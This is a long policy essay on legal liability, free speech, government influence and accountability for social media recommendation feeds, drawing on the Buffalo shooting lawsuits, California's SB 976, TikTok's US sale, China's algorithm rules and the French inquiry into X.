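In May 2022 Payton Gendron, a white man who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Alphabet, Reddit and other companies, arguing that their platforms were built to promote extreme content and compulsive use and had helped to radicalise him.

In this case, a New York appeals court had given platforms both shields. Its decision, *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, 2025), reversed a trial judge who had let the lawsuits continue. The families then went to the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which ruled for the companies four to three on 23 November 2026. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the families' lawyers were considering what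 to do next.

The companies' win is narrower than it sounds, because the majority gave different reasons for different companies in its unsigned, six-paragraph opinion. In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, the law professor Goldman (2026) quotes extensively from the opinions. The majority held that Section 230 protected Discord, Amazon, its streaming service Twitch, and the message board 4chan, because the families had called these services addictive without specifying any addictive features. The majority did not rely on Section 230 for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit.

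The majority relied on causation instead. A defendant is normally liable only for results it could reasonably have foreseen, and the majority concluded that Gendron's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" between the design of the platforms and the deaths. A footnote limits this to the case's "unusual facts", in which the addictive features had allegedly harmed the gunman rather than the people suing. The ruling would therefore be little obstacle to someone like Kaley who sued in New York.

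Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote that gave the platforms a majority. But she agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted the basic design theory. She also had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. She sided with the platforms because Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly and she knew of no court that had blamed provocative content for a violent crime. She also worried that if a correlation between using social media and committing a harmful act were enough for liability, companies could be liable for almost anything their users did.

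Halligan also questioned how well the older law fits modern platforms. In 2011 the same court had held that Section 230 protects a website's "traditional editorial functions", but in her view this does little to settle whether what these platforms do counts as one.

The families had also asked the court to decide whether a social media platform is a "product", according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026). The answer matters because the maker of a defective product can sometimes be liable even if it took reasonable care. The majority decided the case on causation, so it did not need to answer that question.

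In their brief, the families' lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2026) argued that the platforms were liable for being addictive "regardless of content". The dissenters found some support for the addiction claim in Gendron's diary, where he called himself an online "addict". Addiction might explain the hours he spent online, but without the racist posts it presumably would not have led him to attack Black shoppers at a supermarket. Halligan similarly noted that the complaints could be read as calling the platforms defective partly because of the extremist content on them.

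### California's law on personalised feeds

States can also restrict feeds by statute. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids companies to give a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. The term covers almost any feed that selects or orders users' posts using information about the viewer. The law exempts posts from creators the user has asked to see, so a child could still have a time-ordered feed. It also exempts private messages and search results unrelated to the user's identity. Companies must give parents a tool that limits the child's access to personalised feeds to one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit. For now the ban applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, but from 1 January 2027 companies will have to check. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

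The trade group NetChoice challenged SB 976 but failed to block its rules on feeds, partly because the courts wanted evidence about each company's feed. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued separately. On 5 August 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the rules while their cases proceed (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

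Each company had argued that it sends users a message through its feed, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies leave that judgement to software, which uses each user's behaviour to predict what will interest them. A personalised feed is therefore "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", and a company that shows somebody cat videos has not expressed any view about cats.

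Davila contrasted this with content moderation. When YouTube bans posts that promote voter suppression, people at the company have decided that such posts are bad and written a rule against them. *Moody* protects such judgements, and SB 976 does not regulate them. The companies replied that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate, but their own engineers had described software that applies the platform's rules before it personalises the order of posts.

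The companies also pointed out that their employees choose what the feed should maximise, but Davila did not think this made the feed expressive. The mirror comparison is misleading here, because the designers' weights determine which parts of a user's behaviour the feed reflects. They might count a reply as ten likes, for example. Two companies with identical data could therefore produce very different feeds.

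But that doesn't make the weights speech. A carmaker that puts acceleration ahead of safety has made a value judgement, but we wouldn't call the car a statement about safety. A ranking can likewise depend on values without conveying a message. Davila's conclusion is therefore easier to defend than the mirror metaphor, at least for a feed that only maximises engagement.

It is harder to apply to feeds like those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which promoted compassion and demoted insults. Such a ranking expresses a view about what people should say to one another, so it looks a lot like moderation. A company that built its values into its ranking might then get more constitutional protection than one that only maximised viewing time. This might encourage companies to adopt better values, or just to add a token preference for civility as a legal defence.

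Critics of the ruling think it gives platforms and teenagers too little protection. Masnick (2026) objects that Davila protects a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, adds that minors lose an efficient way to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues that teenagers have their own right to receive what other users have posted. That argument would hold even if a feed only reflected its users' preferences, because people have a right to receive speech as well as to produce it. By contrast, the privacy group EPIC (2026) regards features that maximise engagement as a commercial choice made without regard to content.

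Davila took the "dumb pipes" comparison from a separate opinion in *Moody* that only three of the nine justices supported. The ruling itself left the question open. The companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)).

If the mirror argument prevails, it could help platforms in other lawsuits. A feed with no message of its own contains only other people's speech, and Section 230 protects platforms from liability for that speech. TikTok lost this protection in *Anderson* because the court considered the feed TikTok's own expression. TikTok would have had a better claim to the protection under Davila's reasoning, though a plaintiff could still argue that the feed was a defective product.

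### Would liability make platforms suppress lawful speech?

A platform gains little from recommending any one video and could lose millions in court over it. At the rates in the earlier example of two feeds (one advert per five items and $10 per thousand adverts), a million recommendations earn $2,000. Suppose a platform has a thousand videos about eating disorders, each recommended a million times, and one of them will lead to a $6 million judgment, but the platform can't tell in advance which one. Recommending them all would earn $2 million and lose $6 million, so the platform would do better to recommend none. The other 999 videos would then lose their audience, although they were lawful and might have helped people, perhaps with advice on recovery.

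This is the main objection to liability for curation, and it is a strong one. Companies don't bear the loss to viewers and authors, so they have a clear incentive to be too cautious.

Supporters of the design theory reply that a company can make its product safer without removing any content. We can test this by asking, as the court did in *Lemmon*, what a company would have to do to avoid being sued.

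| What the plaintiff blames | A possible fix | Does the fix depend on what posts say? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Stop the feed after every 20 posts | No |
| Ranking by viewing time | Lower the weight of viewing time | No, but different posts will rise and fall |
| Repeated videos about sadness | Limit how many appear in a row | Yes, because software must recognise the theme |
| One video of a dangerous challenge | Don't recommend it | Yes |

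The reply works well for infinite scroll. Stopping the feed after 20 posts affects a sermon and a cat video in the same way, and the user can press a button to continue. People would probably see fewer posts, but no opinion would be singled out. Courts also apply a less demanding First Amendment test to restrictions that don't depend on content.

Gupta Wessler argued that whether Section 230 protects a company depends on the duty it allegedly broke, not on whether content contributed to the harm. A duty to add stopping points to a feed does not require a platform to check what people publish. Defenders of the platforms can correctly answer that an endless feed of bus timetables would hook nobody, and conclude that any harm must come from the posts. That argument is stronger on causation than on Section 230, since a plaintiff still has to show that the scrolling, and not just a particular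 post, caused some of the harm.

With ranking, that answer works only some of the time. A company can lower the weight of viewing time without reading any posts, and someone who complains that the feed kept them up all night is complaining about how much they viewed. But the change also alters which posts people see. In the earlier example of two posts, raising the weight of a reply from 1 to 13 reversed their order. If a jury decided that a weight of 13 was negligent because it spread hostile arguments, the company would be paying damages for the effects of what those arguments said, even though the formula treated every post alike. Other companies would then have a reason to demote arguments, including worthwhile ones.

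A limit on repeated videos about sadness, like TikTok's dispersion, depends more directly on content, though it leaves each video available. *Anderson* is the hardest case for the reply. TikTok could have avoided the claim only by recognising the challenge video and withholding it, and a cautious company might withhold every video of a stunt. Many people would accept that loss to keep ten-year-olds from choking themselves, but they would then be conceding that liability suppresses speech and arguing that the loss is justified.

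The jurors in Los Angeles heard about one young woman's whole experience of two platforms. They did not have to separate the harm caused by autoplay from the harm caused by the videos it played, and they could not have done so from the experiments published so far. If the appeals courts require that separation, plaintiffs will need tests in which a company changed the scrolling or autoplay but left the ranking alone. The companies are the most likely to have run such tests, and a plaintiff usually gets to see them only if the lawsuit gets far enough for a judge to order their release.

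## What happens when governments decide what a feed should favour?

California's law restricts how companies build feeds for children, and the DSA requires companies to explain their feeds and assess the risks, but neither law specifies which opinions a platform should promote. A government can require procedures, such as publishing ranking criteria or giving researchers data, forbid a design, such as autoplay for children, or prescribe what a feed should favour, such as patriotic videos or a public broadcaster's news.

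Prescribing content is particularly dangerous because citizens use feeds to judge the government doing the prescribing. Suppose a feed scores a report on hospital waiting lists at 0.07 and a report on a new hospital at 0.06. If the health ministry could order a bonus of 0.02 for "constructive" stories, the report on the new hospital would rank first wherever the two competed. The report on waiting lists would remain available, and its author would notice only a fall in views. Voters would also be less likely to object because fewer of them would know about the waiting lists, whereas a bad rule on autoplay wouldn't conceal the evidence of its failure in this way.

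In practice the categories overlap. For example, a limit on repeated videos about sadness concerns both design and content. A duty to assess risks to public debate is procedural, but a nervous company may try to satisfy it by guessing what the regulator dislikes.

### China's "positive energy"

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, do all of these things. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other departments. The 2021 draft named only the Cyberspace Administration, as Webster notes in *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

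Many of China's rules resemble the EU's. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use models that induce addiction, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*. China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* adds that they may not use algorithms for price discrimination. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) welcomed the draft's controls on user profiles and on algorithms' behaviour and output, but argued that it overreached by making companies promote official values and demote content that might upset the economic or social order.

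That duty to promote remained in the final version. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Communist Party phrase for uplifting content that supports the existing order. Under Article 11, they must display such material prominently, including on home pages and in lists of trending searches. According to China Daily's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services*, the rules also forbid using algorithms to influence public opinion. Together, these provisions leave influencing opinion to the state. They also limit the value of the opt-out, because a user who switches off personalisation still gets a feed that must favour official values.

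Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. In August 2022 the regulator published short summaries of the first 30, including those of Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok), the shopping site Taobao and the social network Weibo. The self-assessments companies submit are not public. In 2025 Douyin published a longer explanation, which says it multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a value weight, much as X does. It did not list the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much "positive energy" counts.

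The public record of enforcement consists mostly of campaigns and reprimands. From November 2024 to February 2025, Chinese regulators told platforms to deal with "information cocoons" (their term for filter bubbles), rigged trending lists and algorithms that put too much pressure on delivery workers. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reprimanded Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, for filling its trending list with celebrity trivia. The same month, it began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up negative emotions, including posts arguing that hard work is useless. A European regulator might welcome the first campaign, but the second treats a common complaint about the economy as a fault in the feed.

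Fines under the 2022 rules go up to only 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, but Chinese officials have stronger ways to put pressure on companies. In April 2018, before the rules existed, they had ByteDance's news app Toutiao removed from app stores for three weeks and permanently closed the company's joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised for content that clashed with "socialist core values" and promised to distribute more material from official media. According to Legis1, a firm backed by the internet regulator also holds a 1% stake in a Douyin company, which gives it a board seat.

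### Prominence for public-service media

Democracies also tell companies to favour some content. Britain's Media Act 2024 requires the main smart TV platforms to give "appropriate" prominence to public broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer. German law has similar rules for television menus. Regional media authorities there choose which private channels qualify, using published criteria such as how much news a channel carries. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator require streaming services to promote Canadian programmes.

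These laws favour a kind of provider or a country of origin, not an opinion, and they include safeguards. The BBC decides what appears on iPlayer, and Ofcom, a regulator at arm's length from ministers, oversees the prominence rules. The Canadian law forbids the regulator to require a specific algorithm or source code, so a streaming service can comply by adding a row of Canadian films without changing its ranking formula. The European Media Freedom Act takes a more cautious approach to news. A very large platform generally has to give a recognised news outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting the visibility of its content for breaking the platform's terms. The Act does not require the platform to give the outlet extra reach.

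The safeguards work only as well as the institutions behind them. International observers of Poland's 2020 presidential election found that public television had acted as a campaign vehicle for the incumbent. A law promoting public broadcasting in Polish feeds that year would have favoured one candidate, even without mentioning any viewpoint.

Prominence is also much easier to check on a television menu, where everyone sees the same row of apps, than in a personalised feed, where it becomes one more weight in the ranking. Ofcom recommended in July 2025 that public broadcasters' programmes be easy to find on YouTube. If a law required this, the regulator would need data on how often YouTube recommended them and to whom. Someone would also have to decide which creators YouTube should recommend less often to make room for the broadcasters.

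### TikTok's forced sale

American officials worried that China's government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or quietly change what they saw, because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is subject to Chinese law. In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the basis of the data collection concern. It did not decide whether the fear of manipulated content would have been enough to justify the law, which would have been a harder First Amendment question.

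The law allows TikTok to continue only after a "qualified divestiture", and the president decides what qualifies. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a sale must end the foreign adversary's control and rule out any operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. Reuters reported that President Trump declined to enforce the deadline and approved a plan in September 2025. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX together hold 45% of the new joint venture, and ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit.

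The House Republican Policy Committee says that the venture controls the algorithm, the code and content moderation, and that the Attorney General represents the government under the agreement. But ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to the venture. Senator Markey (2026), a Democrat who had opposed the law, wrote to the venture's president that this licensing arrangement is exactly the kind of relationship Congress meant to end. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), investors in competing companies allege that the deal lets ByteDance push propaganda at Americans and take their data. They have asked to add a whistleblower to the case, and no court has accepted the allegations.

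The venture promises to review the source code and retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Reviewers might find a rule demoting videos about Uyghurs, if somebody had written one, but retraining would leave it in place. Retraining might remove a bias in the millions of numbers that the model had learned, which reading the code would not reveal. Neither safeguard determines which actions the feed should reward, because the venture can retrain the model's predictions without changing the weight given to each action.

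Both safeguards are also hard to verify. Markey cites an estimate of two billion lines of code, which Oracle once thought would take three years to review. He also asks what the venture would do if ByteDance sent an urgent security fix, since a careful review would leave users exposed and a quick one might miss a hidden change. The public does not know how much of the system the venture is retraining. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the evidence it quotes is a March letter in which the venture's own general counsel said the work was under way. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) relied on that opinion to allow TikTok back onto government devices.

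### Has TikTok's ranking changed?

Within days of TikTok's US sale, users accused the new owners of suppressing videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and the shooting of the protester Alex Pretti. The suspicion was understandable, since Oracle is one of the new owners and its co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* compared public posts before and after the sale. Posts on these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars. Posting recovered about a day later, which fits TikTok's explanation that a data centre had failed.

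The comparison covered more than 100,000 videos, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). It would have revealed a general block on politics, but it could have missed a modest demotion of anti-Trump videos, because a keyword such as "ICE" matches videos from both sides. TikTok said in February that it had not changed the algorithm since the sale, but outsiders could not check this.

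In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) used software to record the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026. A video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so treating each hourly record as a separate observation is like weighing thirty people every hour and counting each weighing as a new person. When the researchers analysed the records this way, they found differences in reach between the political sides that, by this method, chance would almost never produce. But when they assigned political sides to accounts at random, the same method still found a "significant" difference 95% of the time.

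Ibrahim and Girmay found no significant gap when they compared whole accounts. Across all pairs of one pro-Trump and one anti-Trump account, the pro-Trump account had more views per follower about 54% of the time. With only 31 accounts, though, the plausible range runs from 33% to about 75%. They correctly conclude that there was no evidence of moderate or large suppression, but 75% would still be a big advantage for pro-Trump accounts.

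The study has no data from before the sale, and TikTok's public counters include views worldwide. The venture runs only the American feed, so views elsewhere would dilute any change it made. The best baseline is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), an audit published in *Nature*. It found a tilt towards Republican content while ByteDance was still in charge, so finding the same tilt today would not show that the new owners caused it.

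Even a clear change in recommendations would be ambiguous, because retraining on American data should alter them whether or not anybody wants to help a politician. To separate the effect of retraining from deliberate favouritism, the venture could keep a random group of users on the old model and publish how the feeds differed.

The US law on TikTok's ownership was meant to keep the Chinese government from influencing the feed, but it gave the US government a way to influence it. The legal scholar Anupam Chander told NPR that the law "effectively gave the president the power to select the new owners". No public evidence shows that Trump has used this influence over what TikTok recommends, but the owners might favour what they know he would like without being asked.

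### Pressure without a rule

Governments can also influence feeds through requests, which companies take seriously when the officials making them can hurt the company. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Facebook to remove some Covid-19 posts, including humour. That summer Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. In January 2025 a reporter asked Trump whether Meta's new moderation policies were a response to such threats, and he said they probably were.

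The government had unusually strong leverage in TikTok's case. The 2024 law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per American user against companies that distribute or host the app, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple, Google and Oracle kept working with TikTok anyway, relying on letters in which the Attorney General promised not to enforce the law. In *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) criticises the letters' legal reasoning as a way for presidents to nullify laws they find inconvenient. The letters protect the companies only as long as the government and the courts honour them, so the companies have good reason to avoid annoying the president.

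Officials are entitled to argue with platforms, and a health ministry that spots a dangerous false cure should be able to report it. But it is hard to tell a request from a threat when both are made in private. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the people suing could not show that those contacts, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused their injuries. Users whose posts lose reach will usually face the same problem. Publishing officials' requests would help, because most would be harmless and the prospect of embarrassment could deter the rest.

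### The French inquiry into X

French prosecutors began examining X in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). One suspected offence is tampering with the operation of a data-processing system. French lawmakers created that offence mainly with hackers in mind. It is hard to apply to a company that changes its own software, and a court may have to decide whether it applies at all.

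In July 2025 X called the inquiry "politically motivated" and refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm, objecting that one of the experts likely to examine the code had campaigned for people to leave X. The inquiry later grew to cover Holocaust denial and sexualised deepfakes produced by X's chatbot, Grok, and police searched the company's Paris office in February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk ignored a summons for 20 April. In May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)).

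French officials have made X's complaint easier to believe. In a book about her work, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026). In October the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running harassment campaigns against European leaders and warned of interference in the 2027 presidential election (AFP, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). A government facing an election has an interest in what X amplifies.

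But the investigating judges are independent of that government, and X can challenge their decisions in court. Nobody has reported that they ordered X to promote or demote a viewpoint. X has since published much of its ranking code, which weakens its case for secrecy. Current code can't show how the feed worked in 2024, though, and the allegation of bias remains unproved.

### Washington backs X in Luxembourg

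On 24 September 2026, the American government applied to intervene in support of X's challenge to the EU's €120 million fine, the first challenge to a DSA penalty to reach the EU's General Court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the European Commission went too far in deciding who counts as the "provider" of X. The Commission had treated Musk and his companies as a single economic unit and held them jointly liable, which the department says ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders.

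That is a serious argument about who should pay, and it could matter to every American company with a controlling owner, but it has nothing to do with ranking. The department's broader complaint, that the EU is regulating companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", is harder to accept for a service that millions of Europeans use. The United States applied much the same principle when it regulated TikTok, a foreign company's feed, because Americans were watching it.

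*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission replied that making such laws is the EU's "sovereign right" and that it has plenty of evidence. Whatever its motives, the US government has made its case openly to judges who can reject it. A private warning that tariffs depend on dropping the fine would be much harder to answer.

### Telling oversight from control

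Governments can use the same tools to oversee a feed or to control it. China and the EU, for example, both require companies to describe their algorithms. The difference between oversight and control therefore depends on how a government uses that power. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the rules are public, whether the regulator is independent of the politicians who might benefit, whether a court can overturn its decisions, and whether anyone tells the platform which views to favour.

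| | Public rules | Independent regulator | Effective court review | No instructions on viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 rules | Yes | No | No | Fails |
| British prominence rules for TV apps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| TikTok's sale | The law, but not the full deal | No, the president decides | For the law; untested for the deal | Passes, as far as is known |
| Private pressure on platforms | No | No | Rarely | Often impossible to tell |
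| French inquiry into X | Yes | Investigating judges, yes | Yes | Passes, as far as is known |

China publishes its rules, so publication alone can't be enough. The test on viewpoint matters most, but a government can get round it by enforcing neutral rules only against its critics, so the other tests are needed even when a law mentions no opinion. A court can ask why a regulator pursued one platform and spared another that did the same thing, but only if the regulator had to give its reasons.

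The DSA does well on three of the tests but less well on independence, because the Commission, which enforces it, is also the EU's political executive and negotiates its trade deals. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the X case would not affect tariff talks with Washington, an assurance that an agency with no part in those talks would not have needed to give.

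## Who should answer for a ranking choice, and how?

Even an independent regulator has to decide whom to question when a feed harms somebody. Suppose a young woman using a video app lingers on a few weight-loss videos, and over the next month the app shows her 600 more, including recipes, workouts and people listing what they eat in a day. All are lawful and within the app's rules. She begins to skip meals and becomes ill. Nobody at the company told the app's ranking model to show her these videos. It learned from other people's behaviour that someone who watches one such video to the end will probably watch another.

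Several people still made choices that led to the ranking. In March an engineer proposed raising the weight of predicted viewing time from 1 to 1.2 and tested the change for two weeks. The manager in charge of the feed, whose bonus depended on minutes watched, approved it. An executive had set the target for minutes.

### Control, foresight and cost

We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Lawyers and economists also ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because making that party pay gives the best incentive to prevent similar harms.

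| | What they controlled | What they could foresee | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The proposal and the test | Longer runs of similar videos, if the test measured them | Measure repetition and report it |
| Manager | The metric and the launch | Whatever the test showed | Reject the change or set a limit |
| Executive | The target and the budget | That a target for minutes favours whatever holds attention | Choose another target |
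| Company | All of this, and the model while it runs | What its own and others' research shows | Limit repetition for everyone |
| Creator | One video | Almost nothing about any viewer's feed | Leave out extreme advice |
| User | What she watched | Very little | Press "not interested", or leave |

The company can truthfully say that the young woman's behaviour was one cause of what she saw, but she had no reason to think that lingering counted as a request. Cobbe and Singh's *Regulating Recommending* (2019) cites a study in which 62.5% of Facebook users did not even know that their feed wasn't chronological.

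The company could also have prevented the harm with far less work than its users could. If 100 million people each spent two minutes finding and changing a setting, that would take 3.3 million hours, or about 1,850 years of full-time work. A team of ten could probably build a limit on repetition in a year. The company would lose some viewing, but part of that would be the kind that made her ill.

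So the company is the best candidate to answer to outsiders. An adult who kept searching for these videos after the app offered to show fewer would bear more of the responsibility, but that isn't what happened here.

### Many hands

Outsiders often can't tell who did what inside a company. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), discusses this "problem of many hands" in public bodies, but it applies well to platforms too. New staff follow practices that nobody remembers choosing, add some of their own and often leave before the results are known. Bovens attributes much of what organisations do to "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The manager may have joined after viewing time was added to the formula, and the engineer may have left before the young woman opened the app.

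Everyone involved also has a decent excuse. The engineer only proposed the change, the manager relied on a test that seemed fine, and the executive never saw the weight.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide who should answer for an organisation's conduct. One is to treat the organisation as a single actor, as regulators and courts often do. This avoids working out who did what, but shareholders pay the fine and the manager may keep the bonus. Another is to question the person at the top, who then questions the people below. This puts pressure on whoever sets the targets, but it may punish an executive for something that subordinates hid.

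A third possibility is to hold any member responsible for the whole organisation's conduct. Bovens considers this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of justice, except in small bodies such as cabinets. At a platform, it could mean blaming the designer of the app's icon for a ranking choice. The last possibility is to judge each person by their own contribution. An engineer who left the repetition out of the report would then be to blame, but not one who reported it and lost the argument. This is the fairest approach, but it works only if somebody can find out what each person did.

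A forum can have the company pay and change the feed, the executive explain the decision, and individuals answer for anything they concealed.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits three further obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, identified in 1996. Developers dismiss faults as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software but disclaim liability for it in their terms of service. A company that tells the young woman "the algorithm recommended it" is blaming the computer.

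### Does a learning system leave a gap?

If nobody really controlled a computer, blaming it would be more than an excuse. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can put us in that position. One example is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could not predict or prevent the wait. Matthias therefore thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, and nobody else had enough control either.

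The company could have foreseen that some people would get a feed like this woman's, even though no engineer could have predicted that she would see these 600 videos. In the same way, a water company that stops testing its water can't tell which household will fall ill, but it can tell that one probably will. Meta's own researchers found a similar pattern among unhappy teenagers, so no platform can claim to be surprised by it.

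The company also has more control than the lift's manufacturer. Matthias's argument works best when a manufacturer hands over a machine for somebody else to run, whereas a platform builds and runs its own model. Its staff can check daily what the model recommends, retrain it, or limit repetition. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but adds that a safer system might not have been available. A safer feed was available here, because the company could have run the same model with a limit on repetition.

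In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects outright the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap. Other philosophers have suggested that a person could fill the gap by agreeing in advance to take the blame for what a machine does.

A gap may remain when a harm is of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. It might have been unfair to blame the first company whose feed caused such a harm. But the company could still have owed an explanation because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a forum can choose who must answer based on who can explain or pay. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

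### Five routes

Even if the company should answer, there are several ways to make it do so.

| Route | What somebody has to prove | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company's description is missing or false | A regulator, and anyone who reads it | A corrected description |
| User choice | A control is missing or doesn't work | The user, then a regulator or court | A working control |
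| Duty to assess and reduce risk | The company could foresee a risk and did too little | A regulator, with auditors' help | Orders and fines |
| Liability for harm | The company's fault injured a particular person | A court, sometimes with a jury | Damages, sometimes an order |
| Ownership or business model | Abuse of market power, or for a new law, nothing beyond winning the vote | A competition authority, court or legislature | A sale, a break-up or access for rival recommenders |

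Disclosure is the easiest of these to satisfy formally. The app could have labeled each video "recommended because you watched similar videos", which would have been true but wouldn't have helped the young woman. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because it doesn't require any particular body to examine what a company publishes. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, fear that the EU's transparency rules will remain a "paper tiger".

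In *The Soap Box as a Black Box* (2020), Leerssen sorts European disclosure rules into notices for users, audits by governments and data for selected researchers, and argues that the public needs access to data too. In *Algorithm Centrism in the DSA's Regulation of Recommender Systems* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Leerssen adds that regulation should cover a recommender's inputs and outputs as well as its algorithm. For example, a company could usefully publish the share of users for whom more than a quarter of a month's videos were about weight loss. This would not reveal anyone's feed, but somebody would still need the power to act on the figure.

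User choice works best for people who already know they have a problem, and it does not help those who want more of what is harming them. Cobbe and Singh want recommendations to be off until users turn them on, and want users to be able to exclude topics, sources and parts of their own behaviour. Advocacy groups, such as a charity for people with eating disorders, could also publish settings for others to adopt. However, a company could technically comply by offering controls that do little. Mozilla found that YouTube's controls were confusing and often failed to stop unwanted recommendations.

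A regulator can act before anyone is harmed if the law requires companies to assess and reduce risk, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does. But a company can comply on paper by rating the risk as medium and listing the videos its moderators removed. Interface, a think tank, warns that the DSA's rules on audits and risk assessments will be useless without a structured process that involves a range of outside parties.

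Cobbe and Singh propose a stronger sanction. A platform that systematically failed to recommend responsibly would have to stop recommending users' uploads until it showed it could do better. It could still offer search and a time-ordered feed. For a company that depends on recommendations, this would be a much bigger threat than most fines.

But their proposed rule could easily miss this case. They recognise that innocuous videos can be a problem together, yet they ask platforms not to recommend certain kinds of content, such as videos promoting eating disorders, and to give uncertain cases the benefit of the doubt. A low-calorie soup recipe would pass every time. The rule would cover what happened to her only if the regulator followed their further advice to look for patterns in recommendations instead of judging single items.

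Liability is the only one of the five routes designed to compensate her. She would have to prove that the feed made her ill, which is harder than proving that feeds like hers make people ill. Suppose that 10% of women like her develop an eating disorder with an ordinary feed and 14% with a feed like hers. Of 1,000 women with a feed like hers, 140 would become ill, 40 of them because of the feed. If nothing distinguishes those 40 from the other 100, the chance that the feed caused any one woman's illness is 40/140, or 29%. A court that had only these figures, and asked whether the feed was more likely than not the cause, would reject all 140 claims. The women could win on statistics alone only if the feed more than doubled the risk. Evidence about a woman's own history could improve her chances. A regulator could act on the 40 extra cases without knowing which women they were.

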